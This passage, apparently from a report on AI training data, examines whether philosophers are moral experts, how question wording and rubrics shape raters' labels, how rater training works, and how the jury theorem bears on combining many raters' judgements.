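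Philosophers also disagree with one another. Many accept the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) asked several hundred philosophers about it in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, and around 60% agreed. If the question has one right answer, at least about 40% of these philosophers got it wrong.

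Physics has many settled results that an outsider could never have worked out, although defenders of moral expertise can point out that physicists still disagree at the edge of what they know. It is harder to find moral conclusions that nearly all philosophers accept and most other people don't.

A further objection concerns testimony, the philosophical term for accepting something because someone else says so. A rater can sensibly believe a doctor who tells her that infections can follow careful surgery, and she can use that in her ratings. But it seems odd for her to believe that the care-home advice is wrong only because a philosopher told her so. She couldn't explain to the daughter what was wrong with it, and she wouldn't know what to think if the father had asked to go.

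There are two good replies. Lohmar quotes the philosopher Julia Driver's suggestion that people resist the idea of moral experts because accepting it might feel like losing control, but that feeling is no evidence that moral experts don't exist. Lohmar also points out that people can take an expert seriously without obeying her. A rater who learns that a careful philosopher disagrees with her could treat this as a reason to think again.

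A reward model can't reconsider a verdict in this way. If a developer trains it on philosophers' verdicts, it receives them without the reasons behind them, so the reliability of the verdicts matters more.

A modest version of the claim has wider agreement. In the same 1940 essay, Broad said that a moral philosopher's job includes clearing up confusions in people's moral beliefs and checking whether those beliefs fit together. Singer now thinks this describes much of his own work. Even Ayer could accept that some people are better than others at working out what a moral view implies. The remaining dispute is about whether philosophers also reach better verdicts.

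### Order and framing effects in philosophers

Researchers have no answer key for checking philosophers' moral verdicts, but they can test whether irrelevant details change those verdicts. Some philosophers have argued that such details affect trained philosophers less than they affect ordinary people, a claim known as the expertise defence. Tobia and colleagues (2013) explain that the defence holds only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less open to irrelevant influences.

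In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman first tested whether the order of moral cases affects philosophers' judgements less than other people's. They gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics several cases in varying order. One pair contrasted snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer him your own. Order affected all three groups about equally.

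Their 2015 experiment gave philosophers a better chance to resist. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants judged versions of the trolley problem, which most philosophers know well. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the Push case, someone can save the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Instead of Push, some participants saw a Drop case, in which pulling a lever drops the person in front of the boxcar.

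Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). On average, they rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 when they saw Switch first and 4.2 when they saw it second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. Order had less influence on Push, which averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second (0.18 standard deviations). Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the two cases. When Switch came first, 24% gave both the same score, compared with 45% when Push came first.

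Philosophers were about as susceptible as the other academics. The experiment was large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the groups. In one analysis, philosophers' answers seemed to shift slightly less, but this could easily have been due to chance.

To test framing, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. These are the shares who chose the gamble over the safe option in the first such problem they saw:

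| | Options described by how many will die | Options described by how many will be saved |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

The wording shifted philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points and the others' by 40, though the difference between those two figures may be chance.

Order and framing affected participants just as much when they were asked to reflect. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. This half took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98 seconds against 49 on the first trolley case. Thinking longer did change some verdicts, as 39% of them gave the two trolley cases the same score, against 54% of the rest.

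Philosophers who said they were experts on these very problems, or that they already had stable opinions about them, were also no less affected by the order of the cases. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the two trolley cases the same score when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The ethicists' larger shift may be due to chance, since there were only 99 of them and the researchers made many such comparisons.

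With equal numbers seeing each order, about 41% of the ethicists gave the cases the same score and the rest gave them different scores. As with the kidney patients, if there is a right answer, at least about 41% of the ethicists were wrong.

### How much the experiments prove

One objection is that the answers may have been reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". On that reading, the safe option is better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem participants saw, but answers to that problem moved towards those for the opposite wording. They also think that people who know these problems would read the numbers as exact.

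A defender of Singer could object that the experiments tested snap reactions, since fifteen seconds of enforced thought is very different from the weeks of reading and criticism that Lohmar describes. That is fair about the waiting time, but many of the philosophers had presumably done their reading years before. Those who said they already had a settled opinion on the trolley problem should have been able to report it regardless of which case they saw first.

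People who are equally open to influence may also differ in accuracy. Two people might both shift by a point depending on the order, while one of them is closer to the truth in both orders. The experiments can't rule that out, but they do show that training doesn't stop irrelevant details from affecting verdicts on famous puzzle cases. Philosophers and non-philosophers may both do better on the ordinary questions people ask a chatbot.

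Other experiments have had similar results. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, tested people's knowledge of the philosophical debate on free will and found that extraversion still influenced the judgements of those with proven expertise. Tobia and colleagues compared how people judge their own actions with how they judge someone else's. Philosophers showed a bias of about the same size as other people's, but in the opposite direction. This reversal makes the effect harder to explain than one that repeats across groups, and it deserves less weight.

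The philosophers Horvath and Wiegmann, who describe the expertise defence in the Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, ran a broader test of five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected expert ethicists, but in some cases the ethicists did slightly better than laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that this was not enough to support the defence in its usual form. The slight advantage does suggest that it is too strong to say ethicists are no better at all than laypeople.

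Philosophers do seem to reason better in some respects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did unusually well on short mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students were better than schoolteachers and others at evaluating arguments. An experiment reported in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* found that philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at setting aside meanings of a word that don't fit the context, so they had the skill with concepts that Singer claimed for them. But they were just as prone as the undergraduates to a bias in which a word's most familiar meaning affects how people understand a sentence, which is the mistake that skill seemed most likely to prevent.

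Philosophers may even use their skill in argument to justify verdicts they reached in some other way. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the trolley cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other, as if they had adjusted the principle to suit their verdicts. The 2015 experiment didn't reproduce this difference (59% and 62%). But philosophers who had seen Push were less likely than those who had seen Drop to say that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming him at a distance (22% against 32%). So the evidence that cases affect philosophers' principles is mixed, and weaker than the evidence that order affects their verdicts.

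### Five parts of a moral judgement

The trolley experiments mostly measured verdicts, so they could have missed an advantage at an earlier stage. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral judgement into five parts:

- spotting the morally relevant features of a situation;
- weighing how important each one is;
- giving reasons why they matter;
- combining the reasons into an overall judgement;
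- noticing what further information would help.

Researchers compared six language models, ordinary people and academic philosophers on 12 new stories about everyday dilemmas. The stories contained irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded language that might give away what mattered. The researchers recruited 22 people through Prolific and 12 specialists in moral philosophy, each of whom answered questions about three stories. For each story, they chose the best answer from each group. Another 586 people from Prolific then compared answers in pairs and judged which did better on each part.

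Philosophers did not do significantly better on any of the five. They came closest to a significant advantage in reaching a clear overall judgement, where they scored higher than ordinary people and every model. But they led ordinary people by only 0.10 on the Bradley-Terry scale, which means winning about 52.5% of comparisons, and that can't be distinguished from chance.

Three of the models did worse than ordinary people at spotting relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a predicted win rate of about 41% against ordinary people's answers. In an earlier experiment with published stories, four of the six models, including Claude, had beaten ordinary people at this. Those stories may have been in the models' training data, and their writers had already picked out most of what mattered. Developers have since replaced all six models, but the contrast is a reason to be careful about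 testing anyone's moral judgement on tidy cases, because a rater who does well on a neat dilemma might still miss the important sentence in a long conversation.

The result reflects less badly on philosophers than it seems to, because the researchers compared the best answers to each story, chosen from about five or six by ordinary people but only three by philosophers. A typical rater may also do worse than the best of five, and a developer hiring hundreds of raters needs to know how well the typical one does.

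The assessors were also ordinary people, and may have been unable to recognise a better analysis, just as crowdworkers often failed to recognise a dismissive reply. On average, 73% of the assessors for each comparison agreed on the winner. If the eight or nine people judging each comparison had chosen at random, the average majority would have been about 64%, so the assessors shared some standard, but not a very firm one. A modest advantage for philosophers could easily have gone unnoticed.

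Asking philosophers to assess the answers wouldn't fix this, because they might reward the style of argument they teach. A better test would be to write stories that include specific facts most people agree are relevant, then count how many of those facts each group finds.

### Criteria in place of verdicts

*MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, uses experts but does not ask them which answer is right. Its 1,000 cases are dilemmas with more than one defensible answer. In some, a person wants advice, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. In others, an AI system has to decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

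The researchers recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, 64% of whom had doctorates. For each case, an expert wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Each rubric had at least 20 criteria, and there were 23,018 criteria in total. Each criterion had to be specific to the case, cover only one point, and be objective enough for someone else to check.

The expert gave each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important to a good answer) to −3 (critically damaging), and an answer gains or loses points for each criterion it meets. A second expert then reviewed the rubric and could add or edit criteria, before the research team checked it again.

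Most criteria concern how an answer reaches its conclusion. About 39% cover identifying relevant considerations, 24% weighing them logically, and 13% setting out the reasoning clearly. Another 16% cover whether the answer helps the person see what they could do, and 8% whether it avoids illegal or harmful advice.

The researchers tested whether the rubrics favoured one side. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote good, middling and poor arguments for a randomly chosen conclusion, and another group wrote good arguments for the opposite conclusion. A language model scored all the arguments against the rubrics. The good arguments averaged 0.53 out of 1 for one side and 0.55 for the other, a difference small enough to be chance. Scores did differ significantly between good, middling and poor arguments. So, at least in these cases, the experts could say what good reasoning should include without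 settling the dilemma.

Other people could also apply the criteria fairly consistently. When two experts independently marked whether models' answers met them, their kappa was 0.75. This measures agreement about whether a point appears in an answer, not whether it belongs in the rubric. The second expert edited an existing list instead of writing a new one, so we can't tell how often two experts would think of the same considerations. Even the good arguments, which experts wrote in about 500 words, fell well short of full marks, so the rubrics included a lot that a competent philosopher might leave out.

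For another 150 examples, experts wrote criteria for reasoning within a single moral theory, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare. This takes the modest kind of expertise that Broad allowed. A philosopher can do it well for a theory she rejects, and no one has to decide which theory is correct.

*MOREBENCH* doesn't show that writing rubrics requires philosophers. Nobody asked ordinary people to write them for the same cases, so there is no way to tell how many of the 23,018 criteria they would have missed.

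### Expert scores that don't follow from expert criteria

A developer might hope to go further and predict an expert's verdicts from her stated criteria. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried something similar with nine experts in language technology and IT. The experts had scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. Some of these judgements mix facts and values much as moral judgements do, though they are not moral judgements themselves.

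Lin and colleagues edited a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert. They first gave it only the expert's professional background, then added the expert's own account of how she scored proposals. Adding this account made the imitation more accurate for one expert, no different for another, and less accurate for the other seven. In the worst case, exact matches fell from about 32% to 18%.

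Perhaps the experts relied on knowledge they couldn't put into words. They also described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, like the people in Wu's experiment who gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. Or the editing method may have been poor at using written rules, which is quite possible with such a small model.

Lin and colleagues argue that experts' disagreements often reflect different but reasonable standards, and that developers shouldn't treat them all as noise. Their evidence is indirect, because they don't report how often two experts gave the same proposal the same score. Before any training, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. The experts probably scored differently, but differences between the proposals they judged could account for part of the gap.

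The experts didn't always agree with themselves either. When they scored some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. The paper doesn't give the number of repeated scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight, so they are a poor guide to how often experts change their minds. None of the scores moved by more than a point, which suggests that the experts were at least not guessing.

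### Finding considerations and reaching verdicts

There is more evidence that philosophers lack expertise in reaching moral verdicts than that they are experts at finding relevant considerations. Order and wording affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and ethicists disagreed so much about the trolley cases that a large share of them must have been wrong if there was a right answer. Horvath and Wiegmann's results are compatible with philosophers having a small advantage, but hardly one that would justify training a model on philosophers' verdicts alone.

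Philosophers are plausibly better than other people at spotting morally relevant features and missing information, but this is unproven. They have read more arguments than most people and have practised looking for objections, and they produced detailed criteria for *MOREBENCH*. Yet the only direct comparison, by Kilov and colleagues, found no significant advantage on either skill. That comparison used ordinary assessors and everyday dilemmas, which most adults have practice with. Philosophers might do better on less familiar questions, such as what an AI system should do when its instructions conflict, where few people have any experience.

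It is still worth asking philosophers for considerations before verdicts, even if they are only slightly better at finding them, because an ordinary rater can check a consideration for herself. If a philosopher points out that the care-home reply left out the question of what the father wanted, the rater can see at once that this matters, without trusting the philosopher or knowing who is right about the whole case. If the philosopher tells her only that the reply is acceptable, the rater has to take it on trust.

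The weights are harder to check in this way. Giving +3 for mentioning the father's wishes and +1 for mentioning the daughter's exhaustion is already part of a verdict. Two philosophers, or two ordinary raters, could agree on every item in the list and still disagree about those numbers.

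## Writing the question and training the raters

Wherever the considerations come from, a developer has to turn them into a question for raters. Suppose a rater reads the reply that advises a daughter to move her father into a care home. If the question is "Do you find this reply acceptable?", she will answer based on what she thinks children owe their parents. If it is "Does this reply break our rule against making family decisions for users?", she has to put that opinion aside and work out what the rule means. She could find the reply unacceptable and still conclude that it doesn't break the rule.

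### The rater's own view or a given rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply someone else's rule. They argue that neither is better in general, but that a developer should choose one deliberately.

Descriptive annotation is right when the developer wants to know what people think. It can show which items divide people and which groups see them differently. For example, earlier research found that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. But it needs a great many raters to represent a population. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite used 641 annotators to label 15 examples. Careless answers are also hard to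 tell from real differences of opinion, because no label counts as wrong.

Prescriptive annotation is right when a system has to apply one policy consistently, such as a social media company's moderation system. If raters disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the developer can fix both. Outsiders can also read the rules and object to them. But no set of rules covers every case, not even the 300 pages of guidance that a whistleblower from Facebook's moderation operation shared in 2021, so raters still use their own judgement for the rest.

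Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All 60 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, and the researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
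| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The figures also give a rough idea of how many posts each group called hateful. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

For the group giving a personal view, chance agreement is (0.739 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.67. With only two labels, chance agreement depends on how common each label is, so at 0.67 raters used one of them about 20% of the time. The same calculation gives about 17% for the group with detailed guidelines and 20% for the group with a short definition. If the rarer label was "hateful", as seems likely, the guidelines mainly made raters agree on which posts were hateful and hardly changed how many they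 labelled that way.

Raters given a short definition were asked to apply criteria, yet they agreed no better than people giving a personal opinion, and they tended to disagree about the same posts. A developer who defines "harmful" in only one sentence will probably collect personal opinions and mistake them for applications of company policy. Coyne's complaint about OpenAI's vague instructions was about much the same confusion.

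A kappa of 0.78 shows that people can follow detailed guidelines about hate speech, but it doesn't show that the guidelines define hate speech correctly.

### Asking about features and asking about broken rules

A developer might hope to avoid value judgements by asking raters only for facts. If a forum bans obscene language, raters could say whether each comment contains any, and a computer could then apply the ban. It seems this should give the same result as asking raters whether each comment breaks the rule.

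Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that it doesn't. They invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a rule about which dogs may live in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features. The dog rule, for instance, excluded any dog that was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

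The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code and recruited 3,373 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Some participants saw no rule and only said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted any marked feature as a violation. Other participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then said which features justified their answer. Twenty people judged each item in each condition.

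People found more violations when they were only describing features. The average share of raters whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for the clothes and comments. The gap was largest on debatable items. Among meals on which at least 20% of the describing raters disagreed with the rest, 63% got significantly different verdicts under the two conditions.

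Part of this may be arithmetic, because someone who answers three questions has three chances to trigger a violation. If a dog is borderline on each feature and a rater has a 10% chance of marking each one, the chance that she marks at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. But for 11 of the 12 features, people who knew the rule were also less likely to say the feature was present, and combining the answers can't explain that.

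Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations. One was that people judging a rule knew more about the situation, since a skirt that is unremarkable at a party may seem short in an office. So the researchers told another group what the descriptions were for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, without giving them the rule. This group's answers still differed significantly from those of people judging violations. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the features before the verdict.

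The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they think they are accusing someone. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a small mistake, but saying that it breaks the building's rules could lead to its owner losing their home. This explanation fits the results, although the experiment didn't measure how serious participants thought the consequences would be.

The difference carried over to models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained some image and text classifiers on the feature answers and others on the direct verdicts, then tested how well each predicted people's verdicts on new items. The models trained on feature answers were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. On average, the loss of accuracy was about the same as from randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels, or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. The results for comments were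 the least certain because they varied a lot between training runs.

A critic could object that the test was bound to favour models trained on verdicts, because it also treated verdicts as the correct answers. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that an automated moderator should reproduce the judgement people would reach about a violation. That is reasonable for a forum that wants to moderate as its members would. A company that wants its rule applied literally might prefer the answers about features and regard the raters' leniency as the error.

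The size of the gap would probably differ for chatbots, because the researchers picked items in which at least one banned feature could arguably be present, and all the participants came from one website. But its direction matters to anyone training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. If raters mark a feature such as "mentions a dangerous chemical", and the developer treats every marked reply as a violation, the chatbot may learn to refuse requests that the same raters would have allowed.

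Both of Röttger and colleagues' questions about hate speech count as descriptive in Balagopalan and colleagues' sense, because the rater says what a post is, not whether its author has broken a platform's rules. So a developer has to decide both whose standard the rater should use and whether to ask her for a description or a verdict.

### Dividing harm into rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes an early case of splitting a general judgement of harm into parts. DeepMind wrote 23 short rules for its chatbot Sparrow, including ones against threats, insults and medical advice, and asked raters about each rule separately. Each rule made sense on its own, so raters could judge a reply against one rule without learning the others.

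The developers report that this gave them more targeted judgements of the chatbot's behaviour. When a rater marks a reply as an insult, rather than just as harmful, the developer knows what to correct.

Raters who are asked only about a list of rules cannot report a reply that is harmful for a reason the list misses. It makes sense to end with an open question, such as "Is anything else wrong with this reply?", and use the answers to write new rules.

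Sparrow's raters judged whether a reply broke a rule. Many recent rubrics, including HealthBench's and those philosophers wrote for moral dilemmas, are closer to lists of features. These formats make it easier to see where raters disagree. The final verdict also comes from a formula rather than a person, which is how Balagopalan and colleagues ended up with harsher labels.

Current practice also puts more effort into showing what a label does and doesn't cover. For a tutoring project, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook, the written guide to the labels, that gives each label an explanation, examples, non-examples, and cases that fall just inside or just outside it. For a rule against dismissing someone's grief, "Everyone loses somebody, so try to move on" would be a plain example. "Many people find the first year the hardest" might fall just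 outside, because it compares the grieving person with others but doesn't tell her to feel differently.

He and colleagues also tested how experts should improve a codebook. Two experts had met weekly for six months to label transcripts, argue about disagreements and revise the codebook. The researchers had six language models use the earliest version to label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. Experts then labelled cases on which the models disagreed and explained their reasons, and a language model turned these explanations into a new codebook. Models using it matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the codebook that had taken six months. When the experts instead answered general questions about how to apply the labels, without seeing the transcripts, the best result was 60.5%.

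The experts seem to have conveyed more by deciding difficult cases than by answering questions about rules. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that experts' stated criteria mostly made a model worse at imitating the experts. But the readers of these codebooks were language models, and a text that helps a model may be too long or too detailed for a person with three minutes per item.

Raters can also help find faults in a rubric. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) says that in nearly all labelling projects, nobody records which guideline a rater relied on. It proposes that raters report this with each label. If two raters disagree about a reply and cite different rules, the rules may overlap or conflict. If they cite the same rule, its wording may be ambiguous. A rater who can't find any rule to cite may have found a gap. Wu's experiment suggests that the cited rule may not be the real reason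 for the label, but the developer can at least check whether it fits the reply.

### A reply to a grieving woman

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her husband died three weeks ago, that she has been taking his leftover sleeping tablets, and that she can't see the point of anything. The chatbot says that it is sorry, that everyone loses somebody eventually, that she should feel better in a few months, and that the tablets are safe at the dose on the label.

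"Is this reply harmful?" asks a rater to settle several matters at once. A developer could ask these questions instead:

| Question | Can an ordinary rater answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the reply say how long her grief should last? | Yes. The words are on the screen. |
| Does the reply dismiss her feelings? | Perhaps, with clear examples and practice. Untrained raters often mistake dismissive replies for sympathetic ones. |
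| Is the advice about the tablets safe for her? | No. This needs a doctor or pharmacist, who may also need to know what else she takes. |
| Did she hint that she might harm herself, and if so, did the reply ask about it? | In part. Anyone can see whether the reply asked, but a clinician is more likely to notice a veiled hint. |
| Given the answers above, does the reply break the rule against leaving a distressed person worse off? | Yes, though raters may reasonably disagree. |

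The order matters because an ordinary rater can't answer the last question fairly until someone tells her about the tablets. She then has the facts she needs, as did the people who chose between kidney patients. She may still find the choice hard, since the reply is kind in places and careless in others.

Dividing the question also helps the developer decide how to handle disagreement. If two raters give different final answers because one thinks the tablets are harmless, a pharmacist can resolve it. If they disagree only about whether a clumsy condolence does harm, neither has made a factual mistake.

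Skipping the last question and having a program label the reply harmful whenever one of the earlier answers was unfavourable would be cheaper. That may be the right policy for dangerous medical advice, but it would treat the remark about a few months as a violation, when many raters would have forgiven it as a minor fault.

A question can be hard even when its answer is in the text, as Kumar and colleagues' crowdworkers showed when they looked for unsolicited advice. A developer should try each question on a few dozen replies before relying on the division in the table.

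### Training with scored examples

Frame-of-reference training lets raters practise using the standard described in written guidelines. Psychologists developed the method for managers who appraise employees. According to *Teaching raters to see*, an article on assessment in health education, trainers show raters examples of better and worse performance, have them score practice cases, give feedback on the scores, and discuss the reasoning behind them.

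*Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) reports the results of two meta-analyses, which pool many earlier experiments. Training improved raters' accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations in the meta-analysis from 1994 and by 0.50 in *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012). If accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread among trained and untrained raters, an improvement of 0.50 means that the average trained rater is more accurate than 69% of untrained raters, and an improvement of 0.83 raises that to 80%. The lower estimate deserves more weight because it draws on more than four times as many studies.

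Rater error training is a less dependable method. It warns raters about biases such as scoring everyone generously or letting one good quality influence their other ratings. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note that it can reduce these biases and still make ratings less accurate. A rater who has learnt that people are too generous may lower all her scores, including the ones that were right.

Training with worked examples can change raters' scores without making them more accurate. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes an experiment in which 21 physicians scored videos of medical students examining patients. Some first attended a 90-minute workshop where they scored and discussed four recordings. Those who attended became stricter than the untrained physicians, but their scores were no closer to an expert panel's. *Rater Training in Medical Education*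 reports that surgeons who received a longer version of frame-of-reference training reached 88% accuracy, compared with 80% for those who received a shorter version. There were only 44 surgeons, so the difference could be due to chance.

Practice seems to matter more than explanation. In an experiment that separated the parts of frame-of-reference training, *Rater training* found that practice ratings with feedback made raters more accurate. The instruction itself made them agree more without making them more accurate, so measuring only agreement would have made the instruction look effective.

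Most of this research is about employees and medical students, whose performance is easier to observe than the harm in a chatbot's reply. Crowdworkers who had up to an hour of training with feedback still fell well short of experts at one judgement of empathy. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues had 85 psychology students rate a fictional office worker on video. Students who received four kinds of training combined came closer to expert judges when rating how well the worker did the assigned tasks. None of the training changed students' ratings of "citizenship", which includes helping colleagues and supporting the organisation. In a second experiment with 42 working people, the combined training did improve citizenship ratings. The student groups had no more than 19 people each, so the contrast is only suggestive.

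### Better judgement or closer imitation

"Accuracy" in these experiments generally means closeness to experts' scores, so a trainee who learns to copy the experts' mistakes counts as more accurate. This matters little when the experts are clearly right, for example about whether a student listened to both lungs, but it matters a lot when they are judging how blunt a chatbot may be.

Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, show how much a label can depend on learning one team's definition. They define moralizing as using a moral value to support a demand, whether stated or implied. One of their examples is a remark that women still earn less than men although Germany's constitution guarantees equality. It counts as moralizing because it implies that women should be paid equally.

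Five members of a research project used the same detailed instructions to label moralizing in 150 passages of German text. Two student assistants, who had worked on the project for a few months, marked 23% to 24% of the passages as moralizing. The project lead and two doctoral researchers, who had worked on it for one to more than two years, marked 38% on average, or about 21 more passages. Language models marked 59%.

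Becker and colleagues suggest that the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than their definition and that people find more cases as they become familiar with it. The experts also agreed with one another more than the students did. There were two students and three experts, so personal differences could explain some of this. The experts hadn't settled on a fixed answer either, since the corpus, after several rounds of review, classes 73 of the 150 passages (49%) as moralizing.

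"Expert" here means someone who knows the project's definition well. The experts may have become better at noticing demands that really are implied, or they may have got used to calling things moralizing that most German speakers would not. The percentages fit both explanations, so they don't show that the students missed cases because they were worse judges of moral language.

The same doubt applies to raters who learn a developer's idea of harm. One way to test it is to give trained raters cases unlike any in the guidelines. If they have learned to notice something real, such as a reply dismissing a person's grief, they should recognise it in new wording and be able to point it out to an untrained reader, who then agrees. If they have only memorised verdicts, they should do little better than untrained raters.

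As another test, the developer could give a few training examples plainly wrong scores, such as a high mark for a reply that mocks a widow, and see how many raters object. Raters who accept the score and apply it to similar replies have learnt to follow the guideline's author. The developer would have to correct the examples afterwards and leave those ratings out of the training data.

Imitation is useful when a developer wants its own policy applied, because raters then need to follow that policy even where they disagree with it. The only remaining question is who should write it. If the aim is to match an independent standard, the value of training depends on how accurate the experts' scores are. But if the developer wants to learn what the public thinks is harmful, scored examples will replace the opinions it is trying to collect. Raters can still practise using the scale on something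 neutral, such as the length of a reply, before they give their own view of its harm.

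## Combining the judgements of many raters

Even well-trained raters often disagree about the same reply, and the developer has to turn their answers into something a model can learn from. Developers usually ask several people because they expect a group to make fewer mistakes than one person. A group does so only under certain conditions, and some methods of combining answers depend on those conditions more than others.

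### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority, where one option is correct. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions:

- every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is more than half;
- whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.

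If both hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and a very large group is almost certain to be. For an odd number of raters, n, who are each right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is

P = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where k is the number of raters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick them. With 11 raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such raters, it is right about 98% of the time.

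The same formula implies that adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right when each rater is usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time.

Raters also differ in ability, so a larger group can do worse than a smaller one. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and a developer adds two who are each right 60% of the time. The majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to rely on the first rater alone.

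### Mistakes that raters share

Raters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same misleading reply, follow the same instructions, and may have grown up with the same false belief about hospital infections. If one of them is wrong about the surgeon, the others are more likely to be wrong too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the theorem's assumption of independence "notoriously violated".

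A more realistic theorem allows for cases that mislead most people. It assumes that raters do well more often than they do badly. Under that assumption, a larger group is still more reliable than a smaller one, but reliability levels off below 100% as the group grows.

Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of replies, but the rest are misleading, and each rater is right about those only 30% of the time. If nothing else links the raters' mistakes, the results are:

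| | Ordinary replies (80%) | Misleading replies (20%) | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| Majority of 11 | 92% | 8% | 75% |
| Majority of a huge crowd | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Adding raters improves the labels overall but makes those for misleading replies worse. These replies may matter most, such as a wrong medical answer that RLHF has made persuasive. Mistakes that raters share could also explain why crowdworkers' averaged ratings of empathy still weren't as good as the experts'.

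### What a majority can be right about

The theorem applies only if one of the options is correct. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes this as the theorem's main metaphysical assumption. Few people would question that assumption when doctors vote on whether a patient has a virus, but many philosophers doubt that every moral question has a correct answer.

The theorem can apply without universal moral truths, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a standard a society settled on before the vote would do. The theorem can therefore apply when the aim is to find out what the public thinks. If 60% of the public find a reply unacceptable, "unacceptable" is the right answer about the majority view, and a person chosen at random has a 60% chance of giving it. Raters need no special insight, because each only has to report her own opinion.

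The raters need to be a fair sample of the public. If most of the public finds a reply unacceptable but only 40% of the people who sign up for rating work do, the majority of a panel of 11 will match the public's view about 25% of the time, and hiring more people from the same website will make the result worse. Raters who have no opinion and answer at random also pull the result towards an even split.

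When the standard is each rater's own considered view, a group has no single correct answer to find. If a daughter thinks she should care for her father at home and ten other people would choose a care home, their disagreement doesn't mean she is mistaken about her own values. A majority vote may still be a fair way to decide what a chatbot says.

The question also has to be clear, because a majority can't be right or wrong about whether a reply is "good" until someone defines "good".

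### A crowd that agreed with an expert

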